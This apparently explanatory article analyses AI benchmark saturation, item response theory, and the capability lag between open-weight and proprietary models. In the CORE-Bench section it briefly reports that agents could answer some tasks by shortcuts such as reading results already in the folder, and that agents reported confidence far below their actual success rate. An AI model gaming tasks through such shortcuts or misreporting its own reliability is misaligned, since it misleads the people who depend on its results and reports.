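A benchmark can have a high index even when models still fail many of its tasks. In Cognition's October 2026 comparison, the five best models scored between 47.5% and 54.6% on FrontierCode 1.1. Akhtar and colleagues calculate SE as if a benchmark of n tasks had only √n, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate their results. This treats FrontierCode's 100 tasks as 10 and gives it an index of 0.90, in their highest category. With all 100 tasks in the formula, the index would be 0.36. The five models also differed in ability, since they scored between 23.9% and 45.5% on version 2.0.

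To tell the explanations apart, a reader can check whether any system has passed the tasks that the leading models fail, since a pass shows that a task is possible. A reader can also look at harder benchmarks of the same kind. If the same models are still improving there, they haven't stalled.

### How SWE-bench Verified's plateau ended

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI attributed the slow progress to the dataset. If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 / 500 = 83.6%, just 2.7 points above the best score. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro were rising quickly at the time, so models' overall progress in coding had probably not stalled.

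On April 7, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, averaged over five runs at maximum effort. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 80.8%. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive security work, so a comparison of publicly available models would not have included it.

The dataset therefore had not capped scores at 81%. A score of 93.9% is about 469 tasks, and only 418 were sound by OpenAI's count, so at least 51 of the 82 flawed tasks were passed and most were evidently not impossible. An older estimate of the ceiling has held up better. In June 2025 Brand and Denain reviewed by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five entries could solve, and found 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty, which would put the ceiling at 90% to 95%.

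It is harder to say how much of the 13-point rise came from skill. Suppose the earlier leader, at 80.9%, had failed all 82 flawed tasks. It would have failed only 13 or 14 sound ones, so at least 51 of the 65 additional tasks that Mythos Preview solved would be flawed. Passing flawed tasks often takes a lucky guess or a memory of the fix. If the earlier leader had already passed most of the flawed tasks, nearly all of the gain could have come from sound ones. The flawed tasks' share of the gain is probably somewhere in between, since GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

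Anthropic tested the role of memorization by having a Claude model compare each patch with the reference solution and estimate how likely the tested model was to have memorized that solution. It then rescored the models without the suspicious tasks. At its reference setting, which removed 8% to 15% of each SWE-bench variant, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On Verified, at least 9.6 points of the 13.1-point lead remained. Anthropic concedes that the model probably memorized some of the harder tasks, and the check could miss cases where a model remembered only a function's name. But Mythos Preview also made large gains on Anthropic's private coding tests and on a 2026 mathematics olympiad held after its training data ended, where it scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%.

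Most of the rise was therefore probably real. In February, a reader had good reason to distrust the unsolved tasks, but not to conclude that better models would score no higher.

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, wrote in the Hacker News thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the benchmark was saturated at 93.9%, though models scoring lower still had room to improve. Claude Mythos 5 reached 95.5% by June, but the difference is eight tasks, too few to show that the newer model is better.

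### Why an even chance tells the most

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, explains why a benchmark loses its power to separate models near the top. Its two-parameter model gives the probability that a test-taker solves an item, here a task, as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability and b the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. The discrimination a determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is 50%.

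When a = 1, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Raising its ability by half a unit increases that chance to 62%, a gain of 12 points. For a model that starts three units above the task's difficulty, the same increase in ability raises the chance from 95.3% to 97.1%, a gain of less than 2 points.

A score near 50% has a larger standard error than one near 95%, which might seem to make it less informative about ability. But the score also moves much faster with ability there. The slope of the curve is aP(1 − P), and the variance of one attempt is P(1 − P). The information an attempt gives about θ is the slope squared divided by the variance:

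I = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

We learn the most about a model from a task it has a 50% chance of solving (P = 0.5). When a model solves a task 95% of the time, we learn almost nothing from one more success because we already expected it.

The table shows what this means for a benchmark whose tasks are all equally difficult, with a = 1.

| Current score | Ability needed for one more point | Tasks needed to match the precision of 100 tasks at 50% |
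|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.06 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.12 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.23 | 526 |
| 98% | 0.70 | 1,276 |

A one-point gain takes almost six times as much additional ability at 95% as at 50%. Similarly, going from 95% to 96% removes a fifth of the failures, while going from 50% to 51% removes a fiftieth.

These figures assume that a perfect model would score 100%. On that assumption, the rise from 80.8% to 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified is a gain of 1.3 units of ability, but if the highest possible score is 95%, the gain is 2.7 units. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* converted the same two scores into the length of task that a model completes half the time, and got 6 hours and 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method because, without knowing the highest possible score, the answers could be almost anything.

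Difficulty on this scale has no natural unit. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from models' results and then relates it to the time people need for the same tasks.

### One scale for easy and hard benchmarks

Epoch AI applies the same formula to whole benchmarks in its Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

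A benchmark's slope determines how wide a range of models it can separate. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but to go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its own level more sharply but saturates sooner. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes this trade-off. Someone writing 1,000 questions can make them all equally hard and measure a narrow range precisely, or vary the difficulty and measure a wide range roughly.

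We can put two benchmarks on the same difficulty scale if some models have been run on both. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 95% on the old benchmark and 50% on the new one. By the formula, its capability is 29.4 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and equal to the new one's, so the new benchmark is 29.4 points harder. If a second model, run only on the new benchmark, scores 70%, it is 8.5 points more capable than the first. We can then predict that it would score about 98% on the old benchmark.

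Linking benchmarks through a nearly perfect score is unreliable, however. If the first model had scored 93% on the old benchmark, the difference in difficulty would be 25.9 points instead of 29.4. With 97%, it would be 34.8. An error of two percentage points on the new benchmark, where the model scored 50%, would shift the result by only 0.8 points. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

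*A benchmark is a sensor* estimates this loss of precision for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. A score of 50% would place a model at 161.6 ± 0.75 on the index, while a score of 95% would place it at 176 ± 4. The calculation assumes equal noise at all scores, which is wrong near the ends, according to the post. If the noise shrinks toward 100%, as it does for pass/fail results, the margin at 95% is about 1.7, still more than twice the margin at 50%.

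Reducing a model to one number hides its particular strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The index is useful for tracking progress over years and comparing models with no benchmark in common. Someone choosing a model for programming should give more weight to unsaturated coding benchmarks.

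Ho and colleagues also warn that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Very low scores, like very high ones, hide differences between models, because a model that can almost do the tasks scores about the same as one that is nowhere close.

### How long a score near half lasts

A benchmark can pass through its most informative range within months. When Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, no model had passed 50% on SWE-bench Verified. Eighteen months later, the best score was 93.9%. OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

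The logistic formula gives a rough forecast from these histories. With a = 1, SWE-Bench Pro's rise equals 2.6 units of ability in eight months, and Verified's equals about 2.7 in 18 months. Going from 50% to 80% takes 1.4 units, so a leading score of 50% would reach 80% in a little over four months at the first pace and in about nine at the second. The faster pace is partly due to looser test limits and published answers, and other benchmarks may behave differently. Even so, a claim that the best models fail half of a benchmark's tasks should include a date and be checked again after half a year.

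Keeping tasks secret may not slow saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 were private, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. They did find less saturation in benchmarks with more tasks, partly because more tasks reduce the standard error in their formula, which lowers the saturation index.

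### Renewing a benchmark

Developers used to replace a saturated benchmark with a harder successor, but Terminal-Bench now revises its tasks continuously. A task counts as saturated when every model in the latest generation of every family solves it in all five attempts. Only two of the eight tasks removed for version 4.0 met that standard. Models had refused to do two others, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

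Removing saturated tasks lowers every score slightly. If a model solved 40 of 68 tasks, including the two saturated ones, removing those two leaves it with 38 of 66, and its score falls from 58.8% to 57.6% although the model hasn't changed. Repairing tasks and allowing more time can raise scores by much more. Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 92.1% when Anthropic used the repairs from version 2.1 and allowed four hours per task. With the same changes, GPT-5.4's score in OpenAI's Codex harness rose from 68.3% to 75.3%.

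Version 4.0 combined removals, repairs and new resource limits, so you can't compare its scores with those from earlier versions. If the maintainers keep removing easy tasks and adding hard ones, the best score could stay near 50% for years while models improve a lot. Such a benchmark is good for comparing current models, but measuring progress over time requires running the same models on both the old and new versions.

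### What a score near 100% establishes

Akhtar and colleagues note that when the leading models converge near the ceiling of a valid benchmark, they may have mastered the task. Brand and Denain wrote in June 2025 that saturating SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python repositories on their own.

"Medium" is based on few tasks. Annotators estimated that only about 45 of the 500 tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, including three that would take more than four hours. But Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so it failed only 22 or 23 tasks. Even if all of its failures were among those 45, it passed about half of them and all of the shorter tasks.

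Since then, Epoch AI has labeled SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", and the evidence about memorization and maintainers' standards supports a narrower claim than Brand and Denain's. The best models can nearly always write a patch that passes the tests for a small, clearly described bug in a well-known Python project. Memorization is unlikely to explain most of this, because models also do well on newer tasks when they can't access the published fixes.

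A saturated benchmark is also still useful for identifying weaker models. If a small, cheap model scores 70% on SWE-bench Verified, it clearly trails the leaders even at basic repairs. If a new version of a model falls from 95% to 85%, it has probably lost some ability.

### What CORE-Bench could still measure

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* argues against retiring a benchmark as soon as accuracy stops separating the leaders. Its example is CORE-Bench Hard. An agent receives the code and data behind a published paper, must get the code running, and answers questions about the results. Besides the 15 faulty tasks, the researchers found 20 that an agent could answer by a shortcut, such as reading the result from a file already in the folder. They corrected these problems and added new tasks to make version 1.1, which has 39 tasks. The best agent solved all of them, and several others missed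 only one.

Agents with the same accuracy differed greatly in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex at medium effort and GPT-5.4 at high effort both solved 38 tasks, but the first cost about 60% less. Anthropic saw a similar difference on BrowseComp, a web-research test it considers close to saturation. Mythos Preview scored only slightly higher than Opus 4.6 (86.9% against 83.7%), but it used about a fifth as many tokens per task.

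Equal scores can also come from different failures. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in each of two harnesses, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. It failed only one task in both harnesses, and it solved that one in a third. Since it solved every task in at least one harness, a better harness could still have raised its score.

To measure reliability, the researchers ran five agents five more times each. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, though five agents are too few to establish a general rule. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so users can't rely on it to decide which results to check.

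High accuracy mostly carried over to unfamiliar fields. The researchers prepared 19 similar tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics, and tested 12 configurations of OpenAI's models in Codex. The configurations averaged 90.8% on these tasks, compared with 94.0% on version 1.1. The true drop could be somewhat larger because there were so few tasks, and the test covered only the same type of work.

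A small randomized trial then measured whether an agent helps people. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. They did this in 50 sessions, half of them with GPT-5.4 in Codex. Working without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The true ratio may be higher, because five of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did all the work after a person started it.

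The participants were also the study's authors and knew when they had help, which could have affected how hard they worked. The trial measured time but not correctness, because nobody had an independently verified answer for each paper. It still helps a research group considering such an agent estimate how much time it might save, which another point of accuracy on CORE-Bench would not.

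## Interpret the gap between proprietary and open-weight models

People can use a proprietary model only through its owner's service, while anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it. The best proprietary models lead most leaderboards, but their lead varies widely. When Datacurve launched its *DeepSWE* leaderboard in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 70% and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 24%, a gap of 46 points. On the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks, Lu and colleagues measured 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 3.8% for K2.6, a gap of 2.5 points.

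### A gap in points depends on the tasks

FrontierCode's three nested sets show how much the gap between proprietary and open-weight models depends on task difficulty. The table compares K2.6, the best open-weight model when the benchmark launched in June 2026, with the overall leader, Claude Opus 4.8.

| Set | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Gap in points | Ratio | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
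| Extended (150 tasks) | 51.8% | 37% | 14.8 | 1.4 | 0.60 |
| Main (hardest 100) | 34.3% | 16% | 18.3 | 2.1 | 1.01 |
| Diamond (hardest 50) | 13.4% | 3.8% | 9.6 | 3.5 | 1.37 |

K2.6 looks better if you quote the 9.6 points on Diamond than if you say that Opus 4.8 scored three and a half times as much on the same tasks, though both statements are true.

The last column gives the gap in log-odds, which is meant to remove the effect of difficulty. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and in the item response model with a slope of 1, a difference in log-odds is a difference in ability. If Opus 4.8 were better by a fixed amount and every task separated models equally well, the gap would be roughly the same in every row. Instead, it more than doubles from Extended to Diamond.

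Part of that increase comes from mixing easy and hard tasks in one average. By the same subtraction used for Opus 4.8, K2.6 scores about 79% on the easiest 50 tasks and 28% on the middle 50. Opus 4.8 leads by 8 points on the easiest third, 27 on the middle third and 10 on the hardest, or 0.56, 1.14 and 1.37 in log-odds. K2.6 seems to fall further behind as the tasks get harder. But with only 50 tasks in each third, the standard error of these log-odds gaps could be from 0.4 to 0.9, so chance could explain this trend.

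Even in log-odds, the gap between two models can differ across benchmarks. GPT-5.5 leads K2.6 by 2.0 on DeepSWE but by only 0.5 on FrontierCode Diamond. DeepSWE tests whether a long change works, while FrontierCode also tests whether a maintainer would merge it. GPT-5.5 was apparently much better than K2.6 at writing long changes that work, but only a little better at writing changes a maintainer would merge.

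Proprietary models also vary in ability. On DeepSWE's launch leaderboard, K2.6 tied with OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini and beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 10%.

### What newer open-weight models score

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, three months after K2.6. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists its score on the official DeepSWE 1.1 leaderboard as 67.3%. A month earlier, Claude Fable 5 was first on the leaderboard *DeepSWE* (2026) with 70%, and GPT-5.5 was second with 67%. The revision to version 1.1 changed most scores by only a few points, so nearly all of the 43-point rise from K2.6 to K3 comes from the model and its settings. The top scores have since risen, and LLM Reference lists Muse Wonder Full at 79.0%, almost 12 points above K3.

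K3 also came close on FrontierCode. Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin* reports that it scored 58.2% on the Extended set of version 1.1, compared with 59.6% for Opus 4.8 and 64.9% for Fable 5. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's best model shrank from 14.8 points to 1.4 in about seven weeks.

The gap widened again on version 2.0. In Cognition's October comparison, K3 trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by about 11 points on the Main set of version 1.1 and by more than 25 on version 2.0. In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.4 to at least 1.2, so K3 had much more trouble than Opus 5.5 with version 2.0's larger tasks and unstated requirements. But several proprietary models had similar trouble, so most of the apparent gap between open-weight and proprietary models on version 2.0 is between two leading models and all the others.

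### Turning points into months

Because points mean different things on different benchmarks, many analysts express the gap as time. A simple method sets thresholds on each benchmark, for example at every 5%. For each threshold, the analyst finds the first proprietary model and the first open-weight model to cross it and counts the months between their releases. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones on January 20, 2025. Each threshold they share counts as a lag of 4.3 months.

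In May 2026 this method, with about 110 crossings on 17 benchmarks, gave a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The lag had been smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since.

The method works only if testers ran all the important models. If they skipped the model that would have crossed a threshold first, the crossing date is wrong and the analyst has to discard that threshold. The first model to cross is also often one that had a lucky run, which is an example of the winner's curse. Testers usually run more proprietary models than open-weight ones, so proprietary models have more chances to cross early by luck, which lengthens the measured lag.

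Tiny differences in score can also change the measured lag. K3 scored 67.3% on DeepSWE 1.1, and its lag depends on when a proprietary model first matched that score. GPT-5.5, released on April 23, scored 67%. If its unrounded score was at least 67.3%, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights became public, assuming Moonshot kept to its announced date of July 27. If it was lower, the first match was Fable 5, released on June 9, and the lag is 48 days. The leaderboard gives GPT-5.5's score a margin of 6 points, so we can't tell which lag is right. A lag averaged over many crossings is less sensitive to this problem than one based on a single model and benchmark.

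### Looking backward and looking forward

The lag between open-weight and proprietary models can mean how long ago proprietary models reached today's open-weight level, or how long open-weight models will take to reach today's best proprietary level. Most readers care about the second, but we can calculate only the first now.

Estimates of the forward lag from recent models are too short if they average only the proprietary models that an open-weight model has already matched. If a proprietary model came out two months ago, either an open-weight model matched it within two months or none has matched it yet, so the average leaves out any longer lag. The threshold method avoids this by assigning each lag to the date when the open-weight model caught up.

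The backward lag has its own limitation, which is that it doesn't reflect how far ahead the leading model is now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. If it had scored 400 or 500, both lags would be the same, because they depend only on when proprietary models passed 337 and 323.

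The backward lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind 29 days later, although the model had not changed. If the next open-weight leader arrived 90 days after K3.1 Pro, the average lag over that period would be 64 + 45 = 109 days. Two estimates may not be directly comparable, because each could measure the lag at release, on a later date or on average.

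### Why the estimates differ

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and counted back to the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The average lag was equivalent to 8 index points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model 8 points behind would score 31% if the leading model scored 50%, or 90% if the leading model scored 95%.

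The "not significantly better" rule is generous to open-weight models. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated samples of the data. When Epoch AI required a higher score instead, the lag rose to six months.

For example, K2.6 came out on April 20 with 151.6 points on the index. Gemini 3 Pro had 153.5 and was already five months old, so by the scores alone K2.6 was at least five months behind. GPT-5.2 Pro, from December, was 2.6 points ahead of K2.6, and GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 5, was 4.3 points ahead. If chance could explain a 2.6-point gap but not a 4.3-point gap, the generous rule would put K2.6 only two and a half months behind. Under this rule, having less data on an open-weight model widens its margin of error and so shortens its measured lag.

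How far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity in October 2026, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. It lists a lag of about 7 months for a visual test on furniture assembly.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the lag differed between two kinds of cybersecurity test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the second, models attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was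 nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker because it has few such networks and because a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold method, May 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Threshold method, May 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
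| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Capabilities Index, near-ties count as level | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Capabilities Index, higher score required | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model (K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
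| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open-weight model (Ergo) | 177 days |

The table is not evidence that open-weight models are catching up, because Raschka's 93 days and Epoch AI's six months come from different indexes. The choice of benchmarks alone can double a lag. DeepSeek-R1 appeared 130 days after o1-preview and had caught up with it on Raschka's index. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) used other benchmarks in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and found R1 still 12 points short. On those benchmarks, open-weight models took 8.5 months to close the gap.

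### Why the lag looks longer on private benchmarks

A popular explanation for the difference between public and private benchmarks is that developers of open-weight models train towards the public ones. They can do this without the benchmark's own tasks because, as Cloutier and colleagues point out, a developer can build training exercises that closely resemble them. Contamination would have the same effect. Proprietary developers can do all this too, so it explains the difference only if open-weight developers do more of it.

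Kimi K3 allows a small test of this explanation, since DeepSWE's tasks are public and FrontierCode's are not. K3's lag on DeepSWE was 48 or 95 days. On FrontierCode's Extended set, the first model above K3's 58.2% in Cognition's chart is Opus 4.8, which came out between late April and early June, so K3 was roughly 7 to 14 weeks behind. If K3's DeepSWE score came mainly from practice on similar tasks, it should have done clearly worse on FrontierCode. This is only one model, and K3's poor result on FrontierCode 2.0 fits the idea that it does less well on unfamiliar work. But the similar lags suggest that keeping tasks private doesn't by itself double the lag in coding.

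The public and private benchmarks also cover different subjects. The private group includes advanced mathematics and abstract puzzles, where open-weight models may be weaker. The Decoder reports that K3 beat every other model in a contest where people vote on website code, but scored only about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%. A group of benchmarks that includes FrontierMath will show a long lag even if no developer has trained its models towards particular benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks also aren't fully private, and OpenAI, for example, has had access to FrontierMath problems. Any advantage from that access would go to a proprietary model and lengthen the lag.

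To tell whether the gap between proprietary and open-weight models on private tasks comes from the tasks being private or from their subject matter, a tester would need to run both kinds of model on matched sets of public and private tasks. If proprietary models scored 5 points lower on the private set and open-weight models scored 12 points lower, the extra 7-point drop would be evidence that the open-weight models had been trained more heavily towards the public set.

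### Problems with hosting and settings

Some of the lag may come from how testers run open-weight models. The owners of private benchmarks don't want to send their tasks to a developer that might train on them, so they often use a copy of the model hosted by another company that promises not to keep the data. These hosts sometimes introduce small errors that lower the model's performance. The risk is lower with public benchmarks because testers can use the developer's own service. Poor hosting could therefore by itself produce part of the difference between public and private results. Running the same model through several hosts would reveal large faults, but subtle ones are hard to find.

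Slow hosting can also lower a model's score. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE doesn't count provider errors, but it counts an attempt that runs out of time as a failure.

The harness can have a much larger effect. OpenAI reported a score of 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, using its own harness, but the model scores 26% on the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a simple open-source harness. Mistral reported 68% for Devstral Small 2, which scores 56.4% on the leaderboard. A company that downloads a model and connects it to its own tools may well get the lower figure, so both figures are useful, but a table that compares one model's higher figure with another's lower one is misleading.

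DeepSeek V4 Pro's 8% on DeepSWE at launch is a doubtful result. It was less than half the score of GLM-5.1, another open-weight model. The leaderboard gives a reasoning effort for the leading proprietary models (extra-high for GPT-5.5, maximum for Claude Opus 4.7) but none for DeepSeek V4 Pro, K2.6 or GLM-5.1. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, so 8% seems surprisingly low. But AISI also found it weak on long attacks, and DeepSWE's tasks are long. A rerun at a stated effort would show how much of the low score came from the settings, but V4 Pro was not among the nine models on the version 1.1 leaderboard in June. Without a rerun, the 62-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro should not count as a measure of how far open-weight models were behind.

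Test settings can also favor an open-weight model. Moonshot ran all of its K3 tests at maximum effort. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that K3 typically uses far more tokens at this setting than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests. He suspects that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice, and estimates that it is at least four months behind the leaders, and most likely six.

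### Models the public can't use

These lags start from the day a proprietary model became available, or at least from its first published scores. Companies often have stronger models before then. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's Mythos model may have finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it.

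Raschka's figure for Amazon's Ergo shows how much the starting date matters. Ergo's weights came out on December 1, which put it 175 days behind Fable 5. Anthropic published results for Mythos Preview on April 7, and if that model would have reached Ergo's score, the lag counted from that date is 238 days. Open-weight developers also have unreleased models, so moving only the proprietary model's date back exaggerates the difference in the companies' actual abilities. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that their estimates leave out private models.

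The right starting date for measuring the gap depends on the reader. Someone choosing a model today can ignore models that companies haven't released. A government that wants to know how soon a model with a dangerous ability could be free to download should count from the first model that had the ability, even if it was unreleased.

### Have open-weight models nearly caught up?

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues that open-weight models have caught up on capability and price. On September 1, the best one trailed the leading proprietary model by three points on Artificial Analysis' main index and cost 60% as much. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, K3 scored 88.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8%.

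The Terminal-Bench comparison is weak evidence. The difference is less than half a task out of 89, and models that score near 90% on version 2.1 can still differ greatly, as SWE-2's much lower score on version 4 showed. Mozilla notes that companies ran most of the tests it used to compare K3 with its rivals.

Mozilla also translates the lag into the length of task a model can complete half the time. If that length doubles every D months for proprietary models, and open-weight models are L months behind, proprietary models can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. Mozilla's fit to METR's data gives L = 4.4 and D = 5.5, so the ratio is 2^0.8 = 1.74. When the best proprietary model manages 12-hour tasks, an open-weight model would manage tasks of about 7 hours. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model is good enough for jobs under eight hours. But each model fails half the time at its given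 length, so neither would be dependable on tasks that long.

Cloutier and colleagues find that open-weight models catch up faster in each new era. These models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first model of what the analysts call the reasoning era, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, the first of the agentic era. The trend depends on which model is used as the reference. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks. The trend also describes how fast open-weight models reach a fixed target, while the leading models keep improving. K3 beat Fable 5 on the analysts' combined score, but the analysts still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the products around it and partly because they don't consider benchmarks a perfect guide to real work.

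Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, is more skeptical. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) argues that the gap has stayed at around six months and will probably remain at six to nine months. He thinks that leading American companies better understand which abilities matter to users, and that public benchmarks are easier to overfit. He mentions complaints that Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, did well on benchmarks but behaved strangely on unfamiliar tasks, though faulty hosting may have caused some of this. His doubts are more persuasive because he is one of the best-known advocates of open models. He wrote in February, before K3, and expected open-weight models to stay closest in coding, where public code and automatic tests provide plenty of training material.

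Tests of K3 support parts of both views. Cognition found it excellent at debugging because it runs the code to find the fault instead of guessing. But Cognition also said that K3 sometimes departs from the specification. This is a serious weakness in long jobs with many requirements, where one departure can fail the whole task, but it matters little when a programmer wants help finding a bug. Moonshot acknowledges in Kimi's launch announcement (2026) that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

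In 2026, open-weight models appear to trail proprietary ones by about three to seven months on most coding and security work, with the gap smaller on short, well-specified tasks. Estimates of eight months or more are based mainly on private benchmarks from other fields.

### When price matters more than the lag

For many jobs, the lag doesn't matter once an open-weight model is good enough. If a company needs a model to update outdated function calls every night, and an open-weight model does that reliably, the company gains nothing when the leading models improve further. It had to wait a few months for that open-weight model, but now it can choose by price. The lag does matter when someone else benefits from the stronger model. A company defending its network has to worry about what attackers can use, and AISI describes the lag as the time defenders have to prepare.

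Open-weight models can be much cheaper to use. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output price by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August, but even at 4.6 times the total cost, V4 Pro would come to $1.29 per task.

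On tasks that models sometimes fail, the price per attempt is only part of the cost. If an attempt costs c, checking it costs r, and the model succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is

(c + r) / p

Suppose a proprietary model solves 60% of a company's tasks at $15 per attempt, and an open-weight model solves 45% at $6. If an automatic test checks the results for free, each success costs $25 with the proprietary model and $13.33 with the open-weight one. If checking each attempt takes $50 of a programmer's time, each success costs $108 with the proprietary model and $124 with the open-weight one. The two models break even when checking costs $21 per attempt. This calculation assumes that the company can always make another attempt or move on to a similar task. If it needs one particular task done and the open-weight model never solves it, more attempts with that model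 won't help.

A company with a reliable automatic test can also use both models, giving every task to the open-weight model first and only the failures to the proprietary one. In the example, this costs $6 + 0.55 × $15 = $14.25 per task, slightly less than the proprietary model alone, and solves at least as many tasks. With the prices AISI found for V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 and the same success rates, it would cost about $7 per task instead of $12.50.
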